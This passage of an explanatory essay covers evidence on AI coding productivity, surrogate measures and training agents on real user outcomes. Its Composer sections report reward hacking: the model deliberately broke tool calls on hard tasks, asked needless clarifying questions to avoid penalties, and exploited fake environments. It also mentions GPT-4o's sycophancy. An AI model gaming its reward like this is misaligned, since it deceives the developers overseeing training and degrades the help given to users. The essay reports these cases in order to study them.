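| Whole company, April 2026 against early 2025 | 109% |
| Difference-in-differences, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 46% |
| Difference-in-differences, average over all months of AI use | 22% |
| Only people not using AI yet as the comparison (Callaway–Sant'Anna method) | 18%, not significant |
| Only months without AI as the comparison (imputation method) | 14%, not significant at the 5% level |

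He and colleagues conclude that AI raised the company's output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level, depending on how much of the increase shared by all developers was due to AI. The 1.5 figure isn't a firm lower limit, because it relies on the link between a developer's output and accumulated AI-written code, and developers who produce more will accumulate more of that code anyway. The last two methods don't have this weakness, but they may understate the effect. Nearly everyone had adopted AI by early 2026, leaving few people for comparison, and 36 of the 113 developers classed as never using AI had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-written.

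The gain was more closely related to how much developers used AI than to how long they had used it. The average gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. Light users wouldn't necessarily triple their output by using AI more, because developers with a lot of code to write have more reason to use it.

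### What a merged request means once it is the target

Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust the doubled count of requests, because developers could have raised it by splitting their work into smaller requests, submitting trivial ones or working longer hours. He et al. looked for all three. The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting would have shrunk it. Routine maintenance grew no faster than the total, while bug fixes grew fastest. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

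These checks make the simplest kinds of gaming unlikely, but they don't show that the code was useful. AI may have written 61 lines where a person would have needed 35, and some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired bugs that AI introduced. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't check.

The meaning of "merged" also changed. A merged pull request still counted as one towards the target, but by 2026 it had typically received much less human attention. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of requests to 84%.

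The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that cancel an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. It should have risen if reviewers had let through a lot of bad code. Developers who submitted AI-written requests also didn't do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing over the following two weeks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that agents' pull requests in open-source projects were about as prone to defects as human ones, or less so.

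This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers mostly revert code that breaks something soon and visibly. He et al. also cite Popescu et al., who found that developers rewrite agents' code more often than human code. To measure durability directly, the company could check how many of the lines added by each request remain after 90 days, comparing AI-written with human-written code of the same age and type. This would still be a proxy, since code can also remain unchanged because nobody uses the feature.

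The extra output also cost money. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised output by 46%, about 14 of the 44 monthly requests were additional, at roughly $60 each, not counting anyone's time. Whether that is a good price depends on whether customers wanted the change, which a count of requests doesn't measure.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many requests humans review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. The review targets would work as guardrail measures, but a company would still need to track something closer to its purpose, such as how many customers use the new features.

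### Do the gains last, and what happens to the code?

Microsoft gave many of its engineers access to two command-line agents, Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026. They used a synthetic control, a relative of difference-in-differences. They built a weighted combination of ten groups of engineers who never used the tools, so that its merged pull requests tracked the adopters' over the 15 months before the rollout. They then projected this combination forward to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents.

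Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than projected over the next 16 weeks, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers pretended the rollout had happened in October 2025, when there should have been no effect, and found a change of −1.1%. This makes a flaw in the projection less likely, but it can't rule out something that affected only the adopters after January, such as a product launch. The engineers could already use Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to existing AI tools.

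The same engineers merged 50% more requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks without them. That figure is a poor estimate of the agents' effect, because an engineer who spends a week in meetings will merge few requests and have little use for a coding agent. The study doesn't measure code quality, and its authors work for a company that sells AI tools.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, measured both quality and speed in open-source projects. They used Cursor's configuration files to identify 806 projects that had adopted it, and matched these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) than predicted, but the gain had disappeared by the third month. Over the whole period, they made only 3% more commits, which is not a significant difference.

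The effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both are project totals, so they grow as the project does. In a separate model that accounted for project size, Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. Much of the 42% may therefore reflect more code. More code is still a burden to maintain, and He and colleagues found that projects whose complexity rose tended to add less code afterwards.

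*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that write entire pull requests. It separated projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that already used an AI code editor.

| Projects | Commits | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +3% (not significant) | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted an agent as their first AI tool | +36% | +18% | +35% |
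| Adopted an agent after an AI editor | +3% (not significant) | +19% (not significant) | +43% |

The 43% figure warrants particular caution. Complexity in those projects was already significantly higher than predicted two months before they adopted an agent, so the parallel-trends assumption looks doubtful for them.

A team's preparation may also matter. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) re-examined the projects where an agent was the first AI tool. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without written instructions for AI tools in their repositories and by 27% in projects with them, while commits rose substantially in both. Writing a few pages of instructions takes little effort, so it is worth trying. But teams that write them may also be more careful in other ways. The researchers also looked for the instructions at the end of the study, so some teams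 may have added them only after adopting an agent.

All these studies found that output rose at first in at least some settings, but they disagree about whether it stayed higher. Murphy-Hill and colleagues saw no clear decline over four months, and suggest that newer tools are one reason. Another is that they followed the same engineers, while the Cursor study by He and colleagues followed projects and couldn't show whether anyone was still using Cursor. The Cursor study did find a continuing gain in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, which supports this explanation.

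The age of the code may matter too. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, conjecture that gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. The company with the doubling target saw a 44% gain in repositories created since 2022 and an uncertain 12% gain in older ones, which fits this pattern. METR's first trial fits it too, because AI slowed developers working on mature projects they knew well. But the company's newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause.

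The quality results from Microsoft and the company with the doubling target do not contradict those from open source. Code can become steadily harder to maintain without breaking anything that would prompt a revert, and nobody has reported code complexity for either company.

### From code written to software used

More code matters only if it leads to software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. However, other differences between the two years can affect the result.

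Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. The researchers attribute the smaller gains in projects and releases to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. If AI triples the amount of code but reviewers can read only a third more than before, the remaining code is either delayed or released without review.

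The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose overall across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which may be useful even if it has only ten users.

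### Earnings and hours in Denmark

If AI tools change what workers produce, the effects might eventually show up in pay and working hours. To look for them, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys about chatbot use to Denmark's official records and used difference-in-differences to compare workers over time. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation they studied, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time.

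Their 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, covers 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI, with records through December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard again found no effect on earnings or hours, for individual workers or for whole workplaces, and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The workplace figures matter because some workers could gain earnings or hours that their colleagues lose. Chatbots did lead employers to create new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some users moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

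These results don't show that chatbots are useless. Earnings are a poor outcome for studying whether AI works, although they are a good one for studying who benefits from it. A 3% time saving is a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Workers might use that time to do more work, do the same work better or take longer breaks, and none of these has to change their pay or recorded hours. Even if a third of the saving reached their wages, earnings would rise by only 1%, which the 2026 estimates can't rule out.

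The results are also about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before agents became common. They rule out a large early effect on Danish pay but can't show what agents have done since.

### How much exposure a rare harm needs

Some of the most important outcomes are very rare. Waymo reports that its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 841. These figures imply about 185 actual crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

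A driverless taxi has no earlier period as a human driver, so difference-in-differences isn't possible. Analysts instead estimate how often people crash per mile and multiply by the distance Waymo drove:

expected crashes = human crashes per mile in the area × Waymo's miles in the area.

The human crash rate has to come from similar driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues derived it from state data in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame.

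The comparison still has weak points. Companies must report their driverless cars' crashes, while people often don't report minor ones, so analysts who don't correct for this will underestimate how often humans crash. This matters less for serious injuries, which are harder to overlook. Companies also don't have to publish their mileage. Waymo does, but its competitors don't, which makes it impossible to know how common their crashes are, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The benchmark is also an average driver, but a passenger might otherwise have ridden with a professional taxi driver or taken a train.

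None of these problems is likely to fully explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but the estimate for serious injuries is based on far fewer events. By March 2026, after about 220 million miles, Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With only 3 events, the data are compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

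A simple rule gives the exposure needed to study a rare harm: if an event never occurs in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Human drivers would have had a serious-injury crash about once every 4.4 million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, so Waymo would have needed about 13 million miles without one to show that its cars did better. For a harm that occurs once in 100 million miles, it would need 300 million miles without a case, more than it had driven in total. At 4 million miles a week, that takes almost a year and a half, and the software may change many times in that period.

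The same arithmetic applies to the billing agent. Suppose staff send a customer's records to the wrong person once in 100,000 conversations. To show that the agent does this less often, the company would need 300,000 conversations without a case. At 10,000 a month, that would take two and a half years.

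## Using early measures when the outcome comes late

Suppose the billing company tests a version of its agent that makes staff harder to reach. The share of customers who contact the company again within three days falls from 30% to 25%, but cancellations within 90 days rise from 4% to 5%. By the planning formula for A/B tests, the company needs about 1,250 customers per group to detect the change in repeat contact and 6,700 to detect the change in cancellations. With 10,000 customers a month, it would know about repeat contact in eleven days and about cancellations in just over four months.

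By then the company may have replaced the agent more than once. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, replaced a version that was about a month old. Companies therefore rely on surrogates, which are early measures that they use to predict a later outcome. If this company used three-day repeat contact as its surrogate, it would launch the new version and lose a quarter more customers than before.

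### Why correlation isn't enough

Repeat contact looks like a good surrogate. In the company's past records, 7.5% of customers who wrote again within three days went on to cancel, compared with 2.5% of those who didn't. But a change can reduce repeat contact without removing the reasons people cancel.

The classic example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and CAST tested whether drugs that suppress those beats also prevent deaths. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned the 1,727 patients whose extra beats had responded to treatment to receive either a drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%).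 The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

The drugs had improved the surrogate, the count of extra heartbeats, in every one of these patients. Extra beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them wouldn't help. To explain the additional deaths, the drugs must also have done harm that the count doesn't capture. The new billing agent has the same two faults, because it leaves the problems unsolved and annoys customers who want to talk to a person.

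### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined what a valid surrogate would have to do. In his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition for this is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S),

where W is the version a customer got, S the early measure and Y the late outcome. Once we know a customer's early measure, knowing which version they had must tell us nothing more about whether they will cancel. The early measure must also help to predict the outcome, or the condition would be worthless.

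The new billing agent fails this test.

| Per 10,000 customers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote again within three days | 3,000, of whom 225 cancelled (7.5%) | 2,500, of whom 200 cancelled (8%) |
| Didn't write again | 7,000, of whom 175 cancelled (2.5%) | 7,500, of whom 300 cancelled (4%) |
| All customers | 400 cancelled (4%) | 500 cancelled (5%) |

If Prentice's criterion held, the percentages in each of the first two rows would be the same for both versions. But silent customers are much more likely to cancel with the new version, because more of them have given up.

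The criterion requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's entire effect on the late outcome, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Researchers also can't check whether a surrogate meets it until the late outcomes arrive. This is why the reduction in clinical errors at Penda Health couldn't show whether more patients recovered.

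### The surrogate index

A single early measure will rarely capture everything that matters, but several together may capture nearly all of it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. The billing company could apply this method as follows.

1. It collects past records of customers whose 90 days are over, including their early measures and whether they cancelled.
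2. It fits a model that predicts cancellation from the early measures and from facts known beforehand, such as how long someone has been a customer.
3. It runs an A/B test for a week or two and records the same early measures in both groups.
4. It uses the model to predict each customer's chance of cancelling. This prediction is the surrogate index.
5. It subtracts the old version's average prediction from the new version's.

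The index is μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], the average late outcome in the past data among people with early measures s and background x. The estimated effect is the difference in average μ between the two groups.

If repeat contact is the only early measure, the index is 7.5% for customers who write again and 2.5% for the rest. The predicted cancellation rate for the new version is 0.25 × 7.5% + 0.75 × 2.5%, or 3.75%. The company would expect cancellations to fall by 0.25 percentage points, but they rise by 1 percentage point.

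Now suppose the company also records whether a customer asked for a person and didn't get one.

| Early measures | Past cancellation rate | Customers, old version | Customers, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote again within three days | 7.5% | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Silent after asking for a person in vain | 12% | 350 | 1,500 |
| Silent, with no such request | 2% | 6,650 | 6,000 |
| Predicted cancellations | – | 400 (4%) | 488 (4.9%) |

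The prediction is now almost right, but only because someone thought to record the failed requests and because the old version had frustrated enough people to show how often frustrated users cancel.

### How a new agent can break the link

The method depends on three assumptions. The comparison between the groups must be fair, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. They must also predict the late outcome in the same way in the past data as in the new test, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

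A new agent can easily violate the last two. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did before. Similarly, if customers used to thank the billing agent mainly when it had solved their problem, their thanks would predict that they stay. But customers might also thank a friendlier model for promising a refund that never arrives, which would make thanks a less reliable predictor.

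Teams can also break the link between an early measure and the later outcome by trying to raise the early measure. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, from a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. A team might find that people who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the people who came back because of the notification wouldn't necessarily still be active on day 60.

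Past records can mislead even if nothing has changed. People with a lot of free time use a service more in their first week and also stay longer, so early use predicts staying even if persuading someone to use the service more doesn't make them stay longer. The workshop's participants therefore preferred to learn the link between early measures and later outcomes from past experiments, though few companies have run enough long experiments.

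### How well surrogates have worked

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a randomised trial of job training in Riverside, California, where the late outcome was already known. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and used data on 13,725 people in three other parts of the state to estimate how early results relate to later ones. They then used Riverside's first few quarters of results to predict the programme's average effect on employment over nine years.

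| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Actual nine-year effect | 6.4 | – |

With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, the index was close to the actual long-term effect. The effect measured over those six quarters was nearly twice as large as the long-term effect, because the early gains later faded. With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low, so a few weeks of data would not have been enough.

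The accuracy still depended on assumptions that the early data couldn't confirm. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4 points. The comparability assumption failed a statistical test, although the discrepancy was only about one point.

Online companies have more experience with surrogates, and their results are fairly reassuring. Most of the workshop's participants thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Some of that agreement is probably easy to get, because most new ideas fail and the decision both times is to keep the old version. Two months is also not very long. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop tests with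 very large effects early, so the tests that run longer aren't typical.

The exceptions matter for AI agents because several involve quality. For some users, Facebook weakened the rules that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of their feeds. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. A support agent that gives quick but careless answers could similarly increase use at first and reduce it later.

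Participants also found that the late outcome itself, measured over a shorter period, is a simple surrogate that is often hard to beat. For the billing company, this would be cancellations within two weeks, which would reflect some of the anger at unreachable staff. But cancellations in so short a time are rare, and many customers may wait for the next invoice before they decide.

### Test scores as surrogates for AI products

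Developers of AI products often want to skip the A/B test. They have a language model grade a new version's replies to a fixed set of requests, and hope that a better score means better results with customers. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that the team needs to know whether past changes that raised the score also improved the real outcome, such as problems solved with no handoff and no further contact for seven days. Agreement between the grader and human reviewers is not enough. Schultzberg also proves that this link between score and outcome, called trial-level surrogacy, can hold without Prentice's criterion, and vice versa.

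Even when an early score is strongly linked to the outcome, most changes may still need an A/B test. In Schultzberg's main numerical example, a change's effect on the score explains 60% of the variation in its effect on solved problems. The team launches a change without a test only if it is at least 90% likely to help, and drops one without a test only if it is at most 10% likely to help. Under these rules, the team can launch 14% of changes and drop 6% based on the score alone, but must test the other 80%.

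The grader can also introduce errors. If it is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good reply written in the new version's style, a true improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies reduces random error but does not remove this bias.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco et al., 2026) compares successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. The two versions whose failure rate in offline tests fell most, by 20–25 percentage points, raised customer satisfaction by 37 points. A version that barely improved offline had almost no effect on satisfaction. However, Nubank used the offline scores to reject unpromising versions, so it couldn't see how customers would have reacted to them.

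The link also looks very different for Nubank's other agents. For its debt agent, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For its credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The tests differed between agents, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but a forecast for one agent based on another's record could have been badly wrong.

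Schultzberg warns against such pooling even within one product. In a simulation, the score predicted the outcome well for small changes to the instructions but hardly at all for changes of model. When a launch rule fitted to both kinds of change was applied to model changes, 10.6% of those that passed brought no benefit, more than twice the intended 5%.

Nubank measured satisfaction right after the conversation and the share of customers who needed no human help, so its results don't show whether customers stayed with the bank. The version that makes staff harder to reach might even do well on the second measure. For a company to predict its cancellation rate from a test score, the score must predict customers' early behaviour, and that behaviour must predict later cancellations. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, make the same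 point about experiments that replace users with language models.

### Outcomes nobody has observed yet

When a company analyses a 90-day outcome, some customers usually have not reached day 90 yet. Their outcomes are unknown, and counting them as failures can badly distort a comparison.

Suppose both versions of the billing agent keep 95% of customers for 90 days. Of the old version's 9,000 customers, 6,000 have reached day 90. Because the company introduced the new version gradually, only 1,000 of its 3,000 customers have reached day 90. Of the customers who haven't reached day 90, 2% have already cancelled.

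| Customers who haven't reached day 90 | Old version keeps | New version keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 63% | 32% |
| Counted as successes unless they have cancelled | 96% | 97% |
| Left out | 95% | 95% |

Counting unknown outcomes as failures makes the newer version look much worse than it is, because more of its customers are recent. Counting those outcomes as successes gives it a small, undeserved advantage. The company gets the right answer if it leaves out everyone who started less than 90 days ago, including those who have already cancelled. If it left out only those who are still customers, it would keep all the early failures and drop the likely successes.

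Counting only customers who started at least 90 days ago wastes the information from recent customers. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival, counts each person for as long as researchers have followed them. Suppose 1,000 customers started at least a month ago and 20 of them cancelled in their first month, so 98% stayed. Of the remaining 980, 500 started at least two months ago, and 10 of those cancelled in their second month, so 98% stayed. Of the remaining 490, 200 started at least three months ago, and 2 of those cancelled in their third month, so 99% stayed. The estimated share who stay for 90 days is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 95%.

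The method assumes that recent customers will behave like earlier ones. If the company changed the agent last week, the third-month figure comes entirely from people who started with the previous version, so the company should analyse each version separately.

### A routine for checking the surrogate

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. A company can run these as part of its normal work.

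1. Before each major model change, the team writes down its early measures, its formula for the index and the date when the late outcome will be known.
2. It runs the A/B test, records the predicted effect on cancellations and decides whether to launch.
3. After the launch, it keeps a randomly chosen holdout group on the old version and a comparison group on the new one until their 90 days are over.
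4. It compares the predicted effect with the actual one, and checks whether customers with the same early measures cancelled equally often under both versions.
5. It reports both effects, updates the index, and keeps separate records for model changes and smaller edits.

The holdout group has to be fairly large. Detecting a rise in cancellations from 4% to 5% would take more than nine months with 5% of customers in the group, including the 90 days of waiting, and about five months with 20%. The comparison group must also stay on the same version throughout, or the result will reflect a series of updates instead of the one the team wanted to check.

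The late result will often arrive after the company has replaced the version it describes, but it still shows how far to trust the index for the next version. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes such a check, in which researchers compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months. With more than one month of early data, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue.

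A company that launches changes on early measures alone will no longer see the late outcomes of those changes. Schultzberg suggests picking some of them at random and running a full experiment on each. An occasional full experiment may be enough for small edits, but a change of model should get one every time because it can alter so much about how customers respond.

For the version that made staff harder to reach, the company would report a predicted 0.25-point fall in cancellations, based on repeat contact alone, and an actual rise of 1 point. With 6,700 customers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the actual rise would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The company should then restore easy access to staff and add failed requests to reach a person to its index.

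## Training a model on real outcomes

So far the billing company has used outcomes to choose between versions of its agent. It could also use them to train the agent with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used for GPT-4o. Better outcomes would give higher rewards, and training would make actions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple example from Cursor's code editor. Its Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer accepts or ignores. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

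0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor used a more complicated version of this reward, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This means developers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

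### Why developers want real outcomes

Developers mostly train coding agents in simulations, where the agent works in a copy of a real project and a grader scores the result. If the grader is faulty, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for people, as the tau-bench experiment with 451 people showed. Models may also behave differently in a simulation than in real use. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that its coding model sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries tricks there to earn more reward.

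Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human-made data that could improve a strong model. Human ratings can't fully replace this data, because a rater judges an action before its consequences are known, and the model can't learn a strategy that raters undervalue. They want developers to use "grounded" rewards, which are based on an action's consequences. For example, a developer would ask people who ate a cake whether it was tasty, instead of having an expert judge the recipe.

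Suppose the billing agent starts asking customers for last year's invoice, which annoys supervisors but prevents many repeat complaints. Training on the supervisors' ratings would remove the habit, while training on solved problems would reinforce it.

One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker gives immediate, reliable feedback, unlike a customer's behaviour. AlphaProof is therefore better evidence for trial and error with an excellent grader than for learning from messy real-world outcomes. Human ratings are also less limiting than Silver and Sutton suggest, since people can often recognise better work than they could produce.

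Silver and Sutton accept that no single signal, such as profit or heart rate, can serve every purpose. They propose a reward that combines signals according to the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for months. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

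### Cursor's live training

Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a repeating cycle for training the company's coding agent, Composer, on the responses of real users.

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records how they respond to its work.
2. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
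3. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version on a set of benchmarks to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This live training comes on top of training in simulations.

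In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a persistence rate of 80%, for example, would have risen to about 82%. The improvement is modest, as was the benefit of Cursor's search tool.

Jackson and colleagues don't give a sample size or margin of error, or say how long an edit had to remain. The measures also probably resemble the responses Cursor used as rewards. If so, the test shows that training improved what it was meant to improve, but is weaker evidence that the software worked better months later.

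SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the Cursor product is now called Grok Build.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and a command that breaks the format fails. Cursor originally discarded training examples with these broken tool calls. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never led to a negative reward.

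Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Training doesn't make broken calls less likely, because they are left out of it, so their share grows. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then earns −1, so a real attempt is the better choice. Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the problem.

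The other hack involved clarifying questions. Cursor wanted Composer to ask them when a request was ambiguous, but part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could also ask a question to avoid a penalty for a risky edit. Tab also gets zero reward for making no suggestion, but that is the better choice only when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that share, and it changed the reward until the share stabilised.

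### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and are less forgiving. The researchers say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack becomes a "bug report" about the training system.

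Some kinds of cheating disappear with real users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out part of the missing code. This was cheating only because the task was artificial, and a developer who had really lost that code would have welcomed the help.

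But the two hacks in live training are poor evidence that users expose cheating. The reward didn't reflect the annoyance that broken calls and needless questions probably caused. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring a metric, and it doesn't mention any complaints. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which a successful hack disproves.

Users can't object to faults they don't notice, so an edit with a security hole may stay in the code for months and count as a success. Users may also reward answers that please them without helping, as they did when GPT-4o was trained on their thumbs-up ratings. A model may also learn to influence the people whose responses it is trained on.

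Developers therefore need to monitor behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. For the billing agent, they could track how often it asks a question instead of acting and how many conversations drop out of the training data. They also need to monitor quickly, because with a five-hour cycle a new hack can reach users the same day, although a fix can too.

### Meta's training on clicks

Meta published a more rigorous test of this kind of training in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). When advertisers write an ad for Facebook, a language model suggests variations for them to choose from. The researchers trained one such model, AdLlama, using clicks on past ads for which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture and audience. They trained a reward model to predict which of two such texts people would click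 on more often. AdLlama then wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring texts more likely. AdLlama tended to write overlong ads, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

AdLlama was trained in a single round on past data, so it never received a reward for clicks on its own ads. This avoids experimenting on users during training, but the reward model may misjudge ad styles that advertisers hadn't tried before.

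In early 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to a model trained to imitate good ads. Over ten weeks, the click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% of views, compared with 3.1%). The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the effect could be quite small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

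Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare and noisy to train on easily. If one in 50 people who click goes on to buy, an A/B test would need about 113,000 views per version to detect a 6.7% rise in clicks, and about 5.8 million to detect the same rise in purchases. The researchers describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they analyzed clicks, views and numbers of ads, not purchases, and clicks can rise without purchases rising.

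### Forecasts rewarded after the event

Forecasts are easier to reward, because their outcomes are usually clear. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained three small open models on questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Each evening, the model made four attempts at each of 500 questions, searching the web and giving a probability each time. The following evening, the system looked up the results and calculated the reward, which was the negative of the squared error used in the Brier score.

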